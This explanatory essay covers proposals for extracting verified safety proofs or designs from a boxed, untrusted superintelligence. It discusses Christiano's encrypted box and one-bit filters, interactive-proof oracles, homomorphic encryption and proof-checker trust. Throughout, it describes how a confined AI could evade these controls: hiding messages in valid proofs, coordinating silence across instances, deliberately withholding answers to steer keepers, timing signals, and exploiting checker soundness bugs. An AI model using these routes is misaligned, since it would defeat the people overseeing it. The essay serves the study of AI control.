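# Trusting safety proofs and designs from a boxed, untrusted superintelligence

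## The proposal: let a confined AI design a safe one

A boxed AI is one that can affect the outside world only through a channel its keepers control. Writers on AI risk have discussed boxes since at least 2002, mostly as a precaution against a superintelligence, a system far better than people at reaching its goals, in case those goals are harmful. One suggested use for a box is to ask the AI inside it to design a successor AI that would be safe to run outside a box. The keepers would accept the design only if it passed a check. Older texts call such a successor "friendly" and newer ones call it "aligned", and both words mean that its actions serve human interests as intended.

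The proposal is attractive because people don't need to trust the AI if they can check its work. The keepers treat the boxed AI as untrusted, meaning they act as if it may be trying to deceive or harm them.

Boxing alone is not very reassuring. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers an "oracle", a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates only through text messages. Such an AI could still influence the people who read its messages. The paper recounts experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade people playing its gatekeeper to let him out. Gatekeepers who kept him in received ten dollars. He persuaded them in three of five attempts, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

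The paper favours boxes anyway, partly because walls at least remove the physical escape routes. It also argues that a safe oracle is much easier to define than a safe AI that acts in the world. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want their own values in an AI that acts, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. This second argument is much weaker when people ask the oracle to design a successor. The successor will act in the world, so somebody has to specify what it should do there, and the same groups would disagree about that.

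### Hal and the arbiter

Paul Christiano, who later became an alignment researcher, gave the proposal a concrete form in December 2010 in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He asks readers to imagine being given the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is probably indifferent to humans and would likely do immense damage if people simply ran it and told it to make a friendly AI, but Christiano assumes it is clever enough to make one. He also supposes, "optimistically," that researchers have a notion of "certifiably friendly" code, meaning programs that a machine can verify to be friendly.

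The keepers give Hal whatever information about the world it needs and a couple of hours to run. Hal runs inside a cage made of encryption because ordinary computers give off heat and radiation, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with even those. Hal may submit the code of a single AI. The keepers then destroy Hal, and an arbiter, a tamper-proof program that carries out the friendliness test, examines the code. If the code passes, the new AI runs and may send one message out of the cage. If it fails, or if Hal submitted nothing, the keepers learn only that.

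One reply under the post, evidently Christiano's, compares Hal to a prisoner who passes a slip of paper to a censor. The censor is simple enough that people can prove it will do its job, which they can't do for a human guard.

The friendliness test can also be narrow, accepting only programs written in a special form. Christiano argued that anyone who could ever prove any AI friendly would already have a test at least this strong. Hal also has to supply the evidence. One commenter suggested that Hal could prove that the new program follows from a known friendly program by a series of changes, each of which preserves friendliness. The arbiter would then only have to check each change. This assumes that people already have a friendly program, which is much of what they wanted from Hal.

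A narrow test will reject many good designs, which does little harm, but accepting a bad one could be catastrophic. The usual reasoning about error rates doesn't apply here because, as another commenter wrote, "you have a transhuman looking for pathologically bad cases". A test that is wrong about one program in a trillion would protect very well against accidents, but it may be worthless against Hal because Hal can search for that program.

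Hal can also refuse. One commenter thought this might be Hal's best move. The commenter reasoned that Hal's keepers might then try again with a similar AI and more computing power, and that this AI would be more likely to serve Hal's goals than any friendly successor would. In Christiano's scheme, a refusal wastes the attempt but does no direct harm.

Christiano himself hedged the proposal. After readers objected, he added a note to the post agreeing that certifying friendliness is "probably incredibly difficult", although he guessed that it was significantly easier than finding a friendly AI. He also recast the post as a general method for quarantining dangerous code. In a follow-up that month, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he wrote, "I do not think AI boxing is a good idea." He still argued for studying it, because people may have little control over when a dangerous AI becomes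 possible, and because careful work on containment might teach them how to design AIs that are safe without it. Much later, a commenter who appears to be Christiano wrote under the first post that he stood by the cryptography but no longer endorsed the scheme.

Yudkowsky was more sceptical from the start, and thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify a hostile AI's design before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Others have kept working on the idea. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a December 2023 post, starts from Christiano's proposal and lays out a plan for building the box.

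### Finding and checking

The proposal depends on solutions being easier to check than to find. For example, someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first to divide it evenly is 83, the 23rd prime, and the result is 97. Someone who already has 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication.

The gap is much larger for longer numbers. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by the method taught in school takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Recovering the two primes from their product by trial division means trying more than 50 million smaller primes first. Faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that lets an ordinary computer factor large numbers as easily as it multiplies them.

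It also doesn't matter who supplied the answer. A liar who offers 81 and 99 as the factors is caught at once, because their product is 8,019. Hal's keepers want a test this mechanical, so that Hal's motives can't affect the result.

Mathematical proofs can have this property. A machine-checkable proof spells out every step fully enough that a simple program, the proof checker, can confirm each one. A commenter under Christiano's follow-up noted that checking a proof n bits long takes work roughly in proportion to n, while a blind search for it would have to go through 2^n candidates. For a proof of only 100 bits, that is about 100 units of work against roughly 10^30 candidates. Nobody searches for proofs blindly, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking, but checking still takes far less work than searching.

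It is unclear whether friendliness is like factoring, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians have not settled whether some problems with quickly checkable answers are inherently slow to solve (the "P versus NP" question), though most suspect that some are. Even if so, as a commenter pointed out to Christiano's readers, friendliness might not be a problem of that kind. One defender of the proposal imagined a system of equations in which every solution encodes the program of a friendly AI. Solving the equations might be beyond any human, but checking a proposed solution would be routine. The defender conceded that writing the equations would be the hard part. A reply to Yudkowsky in the same thread, also defending the proposal, concedes that people need a formal language rich enough to describe friendliness, and that finding one may be "just as hard as the original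 problem".

The concession is large. The keepers can check proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them because "correct" was already defined, but even that definition needs care. If the keepers asked for "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", a hostile AI could return 1 and 8,051. The answer would pass the check and teach them nothing. They would know to require that both numbers be greater than 1 because everyone knows what factoring is for.

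A specification is a precise formal statement of what an answer or a design must satisfy. Nobody has one for "serves human interests", and no check as simple as multiplication would show the keepers that they had left out a clause. The same problem arises with much simpler goals. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay on proving properties of software, uses a program that sorts lists of numbers as its example of correctness, and warns that trying to define formally which specifications capture correct behaviour "can be a losing game".

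### What the AI might hand over

How much a check is worth depends on what the confined AI produces. The safest case is a proof of a theorem that the keepers stated themselves. The AI supplies the proof in machine-checkable form, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. The keepers must then trust the checker, especially its kernel, the small core that ultimately accepts or rejects each step. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false is called a soundness bug. The keepers must also trust the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, the hardware it runs on, and their own statement of the theorem. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work correctly for the check to be reliable.

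For a famous conjecture, the statement is a small worry because mathematicians agreed long ago on what it says, and nobody has to run anything the AI designed. The proof can still do harm if people read it. Christiano's example was a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, that also contains an encoded threat to its readers. A theorem has many proofs, so the AI can choose which one people see, whereas it has no such choice when asked for the prime factors of 8,051. Keepers can remove most of that freedom by learning only whether the AI found a valid proof.

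Hal had the harder task of producing a design with a proof attached. Because people will run the successor, the specification now matters far more. It has to describe what the successor must do, and the proof will also assume a world model, a formal description of the physical and social surroundings in which the successor operates. The proof gives no assurance where the world differs from the model, and it doesn't cover any behaviour that the specification leaves out. The Future of Humanity Institute's paper warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". In software, one kind of poison pill is usually called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger its author knows.

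Secure program synthesis is an existing research programme that pursues a modest version of this second arrangement. People write down logical properties that they want software to have, and an AI keeps revising the code until it provably has them. *How to solve secure program synthesis* describes the hope that such code would be more secure than anything human programmers write, "regardless of model alignment". This is Christiano's idea applied to ordinary software. The post reports that the problem remains open despite extraordinary spending by investors and by government research agencies such as DARPA in the United States and ARIA in Britain. Friendliness would be far harder to specify than the properties software engineers care about, so this record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to go directly to designing Hal.

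A commenter on Christiano's first post suggested that the AI instead write a textbook on friendliness, with exercises, so that a human team could learn the theory and build the successor themselves. This removes the need for a formal specification and relies on the readers' judgement instead of the checker. A commenter who again appears to be Christiano replied that he would be very afraid to give a hostile AI such a powerful channel. Another commenter doubted that printed text, read slowly, could take over anyone's mind. Even so, the book could be wrong in one place, and readers would have to notice the gap under what a further commenter called "the best hand-waving ever written".

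A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is like the textbook in that a person has to follow it. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes how two teams, with help from AI, separately produced proofs for the same open problem in the summer of 2026. Two specialists had called the results convincing, but neither paper had yet been peer reviewed. Nobody in that case suspected the AI of cheating. A cryptographer who reviewed other AI-produced work in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* wrote that "Verifiability is now the bottleneck".

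A safe result from the box therefore depends on a chain of parts, each a different target for a hostile AI.

| Part | What it is | What a hostile author could try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | The route by which output leaves the box | Send something besides the answer, such as a threat or a hidden signal |
| Checker | The program that accepts or rejects a proof | Use a soundness bug to pass off a false theorem |
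| Specification | The statement proved, with the world model it assumes | Satisfy the wording and miss the purpose, as 1 × 8,051 does |
| Design | The thing that people build and run | Put a backdoor where the specification is silent |
| Reader | The people who study the output and decide what to do with it | Mislead or persuade them |

Every part the keepers rely on must hold, so Hal needs only one to fail. If the keepers were 95% sure of each of the five parts, and the faults were independent, they could be about 77% sure of all five. Even that figure holds only if they can judge each part as well as Hal can.

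## Limiting what the AI can say

Suppose Hal hands over a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a flawless checker accepts it. The keepers now know that the hypothesis is true, but the proof is also a long text by a hostile superintelligence, and it could carry other messages, such as the encoded threat that worried Christiano. For example, where two steps don't depend on each other, Hal can put either one first. A proof with 1,000 such pairs has 2^1000 correct versions, all of which the checker would accept. By choosing among them, Hal could send 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices, enough for about 125 characters of text.

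Even a correct answer can do harm. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* Christiano gives the example of a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. A checker that rejects only wrong answers would accept this program. Christiano proposes keeping the answer inside the box and letting out only the checker's verdict.

### One bit at a time

Christiano describes the AI as a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy human civilisation but cares even more about its own fate. Its owners can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can't reach humans. They can also conjure a new genie for each question. The genie stands for an AI that wants its keepers to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. The keepers would shut the AI down after one answer and then press whichever button it had earned.

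The genie submits its proof to a filter, which checks it and reports only whether it received a valid proof. The filter accepts submissions for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends, because the genie could otherwise use the timing of the report to send a signal.

A genie can't fake success, because the filter reports success only when it receives a valid proof. The genie can lie only by withholding a proof it has, and it then loses what it wants most. Some genies will face a question that has no answer, and the keepers will punish these too, because they can't tell inability from refusal. Christiano thought this harmless, since a genie without a proof can't make the filter report anything except failure.

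Learning that a proof exists is much less useful than having it, but the keepers can recover the whole text by asking enough yes-or-no questions. Suppose a theorem's shortest valid proofs are 1010 and 1100. The keepers ask one genie for a one-bit proof, the next for a two-bit proof, and so on until the fourth succeeds. They ask a fifth genie for a four-bit proof that begins with 0. It fails, so the proof must begin with 1. The sixth finds one that begins with 10. The seventh can't find one that begins with 100, which leaves 101, and the eighth finds 1010.

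The keepers now have the whole proof after eight questions, or two per bit. It is the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of equal length, the first in numerical order, so no genie got to pick it. But the method is extremely slow. A proof of ten million bits would take 20 million questions, or about 380 years if they were asked one after another at ten minutes each.

Christiano also had a faster version, which needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The keepers use half of these to find the proof's length. They first ask for a proof of at most 500 billion bits, then at most 250 or 750 billion depending on the answer, halving the remaining range each time. Forty questions are enough because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

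The other 40 questions single out one proof among the many that may have this length. The keepers add random constraints that each rule out about half of all possible proofs. A constraint might require an even number of 1s at a randomly chosen set of positions. If N proofs are valid, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints. With 1,000 valid proofs, ten constraints leave about one.

The keepers don't know N, so they search for the right number of constraints, again by halving the range. There are only 2^n strings of n bits, so N is at most 2^n and the keepers never need many more than n constraints. For a trillion-bit proof, this search takes another 40 questions. The total is 2 × log₂(10^12), or about 80 questions, which take a little over 13 hours at ten minutes each.

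A final genie then sends its entire proof out through the filter. Normally this would let the genie choose which proof to send, but here it can find only one that satisfies all the constraints. The result is a random valid proof instead of the first in order.

Neither version protects people when the typical solution to a problem is dangerous. Christiano suggested, for example, that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. He claimed only that the genie couldn't steer people towards a worse solution than they would get by chance.

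### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without communicating. He appealed to timeless decision theory, his account of rational choice, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for every other agent that reasons as it does. Each genie could work out that other genies face similar questions, predict what they will do, and settle on the same plan.

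Suppose, in the four-bit example, that 1010 is harmless and 1100 contains a message that would help an AI escape. The genies all decide to behave as if 1010 didn't exist. The first five answers stay the same. The sixth genie, which has to find a proof that begins with 10, keeps quiet about 1010 and accepts its punishment. The keepers conclude that the proof begins with 11, and the next two genies truthfully lead them to 1100. The genies have chosen which proof the keepers receive with only one false silence in eight answers, and the proof is still valid.

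The genies can cooperate even if they have different goals. A commenter under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagined one genie that wants paperclips, another that wants staples, and others that want buckets or spoons. They could all help free an AI that makes some of each. Each genie would get less than if it ruled the world alone, but more than it could get from inside a bottle.

Christiano replied that this would break the scheme, but only if the genies had the wrong preferences. If a genie values its own release above everything else, the others can offer nothing to make up for losing it. Another commenter made the same point by contrasting the genies with players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each of Christiano's genies would rather have everyone answer honestly than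 have everyone join the plot, because honesty keeps it from punishment.

Christiano gave examples of suitable goals. An AI might want only to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible, or to have its reward button pressed before its punishment button. The order of the buttons matters because an AI that simply wanted many presses of the reward button might accept punishment now if it trusted an escaped successor to press the reward button many times later.

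I doubt that any reader could accept this reply and still call the AI untrusted.

The keepers wanted to check the AI's work so that its motives wouldn't matter, but the scheme now works only if they know exactly what the AI's top goal is. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who can give an AI a goal that stays fixed while the AI rewrites itself has solved a hard part of the alignment problem. Christiano granted that this requirement was real but thought it much easier to meet than friendliness, because "press this button first" is far simpler to write down than what humans value.

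Two other commenters persuaded him that even suitable goals weren't enough. One, cousin_it, worried about what an AI might believe about the world outside its box. An AI that considers every world its program could be running in might infer that humans run many boxed AIs, or that aliens have built an AI that could help it, and then act on deals with minds it has never met. Another commenter doubted that a real superintelligence would reason this way, because the ideal form of such reasoning requires infinite time and memory.

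Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, added a simpler point about two years later. A genie might commit to the plot before looking for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be one of the winners. In the four-bit example, five of the eight genies fail and are punished whether they are all honest or plot to deliver 1100. A genie that doesn't know which question it will get therefore runs the same risk either way. The plot also gets the harmful message out, so even a genie that cares most about its own release could prefer to join.

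In a note on the post, Christiano compares his mistake to an argument about Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds a thousand dollars, and the other holds a million only if the predictor expected the person to leave the thousand behind. The argument for taking both boxes is that, whatever they already hold, taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the second. Yet the people who take only the second box get the million. Christiano rejected the argument for taking both, and he came to see that his case for honest genies had the same form.

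He concluded that he would need a way to prove statements of the form "a rational agent will do X", and nobody had one. For example, he couldn't rule out that an AI would leave its reward button alone because it suspected it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on its restraint. He later added, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

Nobody has shown that superintelligent AIs would coordinate in this way. But the scheme was supposed to be safe against any plan a genie could think of, and Christiano could no longer claim that. A "yes" still means that the filter received a valid proof, provided that the filter has no bugs. The problem arises when the keepers treat a "no" as information and base the next question on it.

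### Proving that something doesn't exist

The genies in the example won because the keepers took silence as evidence that no proof began with 10. The keepers would be much safer if the AI had to prove that no such proof existed. Proving that something exists is usually simple, since the AI can produce it, but proving that nothing of the kind exists may mean ruling out an enormous number of candidates. Interactive proofs offer a way around this. A weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, choosing its questions partly at random.

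The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Only the pattern of connections matters, so moving or renaming the dots doesn't change the graph. Suppose one graph has four dots in a row, each joined to the next, and another has one dot joined to each of three others, like a star. Both have four dots and three lines, but they are different graphs because only the star has a dot with three lines.

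Anyone can see this with four dots, but comparing two graphs with thousands of dots can be very hard. If they are the same, a prover can show it by listing which dot in one corresponds to which dot in the other. If they differ, nobody knows a comparably short piece of evidence that would work for every pair. The verifier can still test the claim that they differ:

1. It flips a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
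2. It renames the dots of that graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. It asks the prover which of the two graphs this was.

If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. In the small example, it would look for a dot with three lines. But if the prover is lying and the graphs are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be wrong half the time.

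Each further round halves a liar's chance of getting through, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds, less than one in a million after 20, and less than one in a trillion after 40. The verifier only flips coins and renames dots, and never has to compare the graphs itself. A liar's intelligence doesn't help, because the shuffled copy contains no trace of the coin flip. The prover must not be able to see the coin, because a boxed AI that could read or predict the verifier's random numbers would pass every round.

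### The IP-oracle

A 2022 proposal on LessWrong would run an interactive proof inside the box. The AI is the prover, a simple program is the verifier, and only the verifier's verdict leaves the box. The author calls this an IP-oracle, after IP, the class of problems that interactive proofs can settle.

Christiano's filter covers NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a short piece of evidence can confirm a "yes". Interactive proofs cover PSPACE, a class that appears to be far larger. It contains every problem that a computer could solve, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem that interactive proofs cover exactly this class, IP = PSPACE, dates from around 1990. It depends on the verifier's randomness. If the AI could predict every question, interactive proofs would cover only NP.

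Finding the shortest valid proof, or the first in order if several are equally short, is a problem in PSPACE. A computer could check every possible string, starting with the shortest, and reuse the same memory for each one, though the search could take an extremely long time. The theorem therefore guarantees that an AI could convince a verifier which proof comes first, and there is only one right answer.

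This repairs the flaw in Christiano's scheme. When the keepers ask about proofs that begin with 10, they no longer move on to 11 if the AI stays silent. The AI would have to convince the verifier that no such proof exists, and since 1010 is one, it could succeed only by extraordinary luck. The AI can therefore give the keepers only 1010 or nothing, whatever it wants and whether or not it coordinates with other AIs.

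This makes the AI's task much harder. Christiano had asked only for the shortest proof the genie could find. When a reader suggested that the genie should also prove that no shorter one existed, he answered that he very much doubted it could. Interactive proofs make such a claim easy to check, but the AI still has to establish it. The 2022 proposal leaves open how much extra work this would be. The theorem guarantees only that the AI can compute its replies in limited memory, and such a computation could easily outlast the universe. For a theorem whose shortest proof runs to thousands of bits, an honest AI might fail every time unless it found some shortcut.

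The keepers also have to state their question mathematically, which limits what they can ask. The author hoped the method might yield designs for software, hardware or perhaps nanotechnology, but wasn't sure anyone could write a specification for nanotechnology.

### Refusal and timing

Even a perfect IP-oracle lets the AI choose whether to answer. The keepers have to allow for failure because some questions really are too hard, so a hostile AI can pretend to fail on others. The proposal's author worried that an AI might withhold some answers to steer people towards other questions, and eventually towards a plan that suits it. The author considered this a possibly fatal problem.

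For example, the keepers might list three designs in order of preference and plan to build the first one that the AI can supply. The AI could supply all three, but it expects to benefit from the third, so it deliberately fails to supply the first two. This lets the AI choose what people build, even though every answer that leaves the box is correct.

The author suggests that, because people choose which AIs to run, they can give the same questions to several AIs, compare the results with how hard the questions seem, and modify or stop using any AI that appears to hold back. This works only if people can judge how hard a question is for a superintelligence, and they probably can't. Several AIs might also withhold the same answers, for the same reason that Christiano's scheme fails.

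The other defence is to decide in advance what to ask after each possible answer. The AI can still choose among the plan's branches, as the three designs show, but the keepers can check the branches beforehand and remove any outcome they wouldn't accept. This is manageable for three designs, but 20 yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers before it, produce more than a million branches. The author also feared that nobody might be able to write a good enough plan in advance.

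The AI may also be able to send information by choosing when it answers. If the verdict left the box as soon as it was ready, an AI that could time its answer to the millisecond would have 600,000 moments to choose from in ten minutes. Its choice could carry about 19 bits, far more than the one bit the keepers meant to allow. The author, like Christiano, solves this by releasing the verdict at a fixed time and treating an AI that hasn't answered by then as having failed.

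These defences assume that only the verdict leaves the box. But a computer also gives off heat and radiation, and its power use varies with what it is computing.

### Running the AI in encrypted form

To prevent such leaks, Christiano proposed homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read. A simple version works for addition. Suppose someone wants a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. The person adds a secret random number to each, say 1,320 and 2,481, and hands over 1,325 and 2,488. The stranger returns the sum, 3,813. Subtracting the two secret numbers leaves 12.

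Fully homomorphic encryption does this for multiplication as well as addition, and those two operations are enough to build any computation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009, shortly before Christiano wrote his posts. Anyone can use its public key to encrypt data and compute on it, but reading the result requires the secret key.

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* applies this to Hal. The keepers encrypt Hal's program and run it without decrypting it, so Hal's output is encrypted too. The arbiter's test and any successor that passes it also run in encrypted form. The keepers decrypt only the one-bit verdict and the successor's message.

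The encryption should also stop Hal from leaking information in any other way. Suppose a computer is running one of two encrypted programs of the same size, Hal or something harmless. If Hal could detectably affect the computer's heat or radiation, an observer could use the difference to tell which program was running. But the encryption is supposed to make the two indistinguishable to anyone without the secret key, so Hal could send a signal only if the encryption were broken. The computer can't detect whether Hal has finished, so the keepers have to fix the running time in advance, which also solves the timing problem.

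*FHE can't save us*, a 2024 post that argues against encrypted boxes, says the most natural way to box an AI with such encryption is to encrypt its whole development, including training and safety tests. The developers decrypt the finished AI only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. Otherwise they delete it and learn only that it failed.

Encryption also prevents the AI's keepers from seeing how Hal reasons or why a test failed, unless they decrypt more than the one bit. A group that hoped to catch a deceptive AI by inspecting its internal workings couldn't do so while the AI was in the box.

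The guarantee also depends on the key staying secret. Decrypting even one bit means computing with the key, which gives off radiation that a sufficiently capable AI might use to recover it. Christiano suggested decrypting on a quantum computer, or destroying most of the key so that what remained could decrypt only a legitimate answer. The second idea needed cryptographic tools that didn't yet exist.

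### Whether the encryption would hold

The least certain assumption is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve. Gentry's scheme is secure only if this is true, and nobody has proved it. Cryptographers believe it because many capable people have tried to solve these problems and failed. That is weaker evidence when the adversary is a superintelligence, because the encryption has to withstand any method Hal could discover, including those no human has thought of.

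AI systems began to find such methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a new attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had withstood two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours, roughly $100,000 of computing, and occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

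The attack doesn't apply to an encrypted box, because it exploits a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice. Anthropic stresses that it doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. But the attack shows that two years of human review can miss something an AI finds in less than three days.

Anthropic's results from November come closer to the mathematical problems that the box's encryption relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some problems about "structured" lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster, and many of the more efficient homomorphic schemes use them. As keys get longer, the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

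For the key sizes in use today, though, the attack is worse than the older ones. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. CIRG expects improvements soon but can't say whether they will matter in practice. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices. Its other results strengthened the theoretical support for unstructured lattices. Anyone building an encrypted box now would have good reason to choose them and accept the loss of speed.

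*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have further unpublished findings, and that these prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. It also notes that some people consider the coverage overblown. If the reports are right, published results are a poor guide to what even present AIs can break.

A box could avoid the assumption. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposes homomorphic schemes that no amount of computing power could break, because the encrypted data contains no information about the original. However, these schemes run only on quantum computers, and no existing quantum computer could run even a modest AI.

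Even ordinary homomorphic encryption is very slow. Estimates commonly say it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the same program unencrypted. Christiano wanted to give Hal a couple of hours to think. With encryption, two hours of Hal's thinking would take about 83 days on the same hardware at the low end of that range, and about 228 years at the high end. Christiano expected the methods to improve over the following decades, and faster chips would also help. But a superintelligence would probably strain the available hardware even without encryption, and a developer who used encryption would have to hope that nobody else ran a similar AI without it.

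## The program that checks the proof

Even if the box holds, its keepers learn only that a program accepted Hal's proof. If the program has a soundness bug, its acceptance may be worthless as evidence. Hal has good reason to look for such a bug, because exploiting it would let Hal pass off an unsafe successor as safe, and could be much easier than designing a safe one.

### How a proof assistant works

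A proof assistant is software for writing machine-checkable proofs. Two examples are Lean, which is popular with mathematicians, and Rocq, formerly called Coq. Most of the code helps people find proofs. Users enter commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or search a library for a useful theorem, and an AI can now choose the tactics for them. None of this has to be reliable, because the tactics must produce a complete proof in a very plain formal language, and the kernel checks every step.

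Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,051 isn't prime. A tactic could look for factors by trying one divisor after another, checking a table or asking an AI. It then gives the kernel 83 and 97, and the kernel only has to multiply them. If a faulty tactic supplies the wrong factors, the kernel rejects the proof. This is why, according to Lean's manual, bugs in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the whole system.

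Suppose a bug in the kernel lets Hal prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. Then 8,051 equals 2, so it is prime. Because everything follows from a contradiction, Hal could just as easily prove that any program is friendly. The bug could be anywhere in the kernel and needn't be related to friendliness.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

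*Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), by the computer scientist George Necula, describes a way to use small checkers on untrusted software. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of the computer's memory. The program's author then sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the program a formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe, and checks that the proof establishes this formula.

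The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the recipient's software will usually compute a different formula, which the old proof won't prove. If the proof is still valid, the altered program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Peter Lee tried this on filters that sort network traffic inside an operating system. Their filters ran faster than ones that checked each memory access as it happened, because the recipient had checked the proof once, in advance. Hal's arbiter could work the same way if somebody could write friendliness down as a safety policy.

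Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended the idea to advanced AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). An AI would write both the program and the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligence can't prove a falsehood, so people would need to understand only the specification and a proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines.

If the axioms are true and the rules are sound, no valid proof of a falsehood exists, so even a superintelligence can't find one. But Hal only needs a file that a particular program on a particular computer will accept, and a bug in that program can make it accept an invalid proof of a false statement.

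### How Lean handles hostile proofs

Lean's developers have a procedure for this situation. Their reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

For an honest proof, the user only has to look for two blue ticks beside the theorem. The ticks are poor evidence if the proof might be malicious, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. That code might change Lean's notation so that the theorem on the screen isn't the one Lean proved, or it might take over the computer. The manual therefore recommends stricter checks for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and "unaligned AI".

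These checks use a tool that Lean's developers first built for mathematics competitions between AI models. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. People write the theorem they want in a file of their own, the "challenge", and leave the proof blank. They also list the axioms that a proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.
2. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the proof's code can change on the computer.
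3. In another sandbox, it exports the result as plain data, with the steps of the proof but no code that could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the theorem with the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the theorem uses.
5. It confirms that the proof uses no axiom missing from the list.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

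Suppose the challenge is to prove the false statement that 8,051 is prime. Hal could redefine "prime" to mean "odd", but the fourth step would show that its definition differs from the one in the challenge. Hal could also add an axiom stating that 8,051 is prime, but the fifth step would detect it. Only the sixth step depends on the kernel.

If the keepers open Hal's file in an ordinary editor before running Comparator, the file's code may rewrite the challenge, and Comparator will then check the wrong theorem.

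Even with this procedure, the trusted base is large. It includes Lean's logic, Comparator, the operating system and the hardware. At least one of the kernels must reject any false proof. The sandbox must also contain Hal's code, and Comparator's instructions already include a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox. Hal's keepers could avoid relying on the sandbox by accepting only the exported data, so that none of Hal's code would run. They would still need sound kernels and a challenge that matches what they meant.

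### The bugs of 2026

People used to find soundness bugs only rarely. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about another checker for Lean, says this is partly because the bugs tend to lie in places that developers haven't tested much, since it never occurred to them that something could go wrong there. In 2026 AI models began to find these places. People using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

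Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

Comparator missed the next bug, which came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

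It was false. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the proof used this gap to reach a contradiction. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it. Release notes published the same day by Lean (2026) confirm that a malicious proof could use the bug "even when using comparator".

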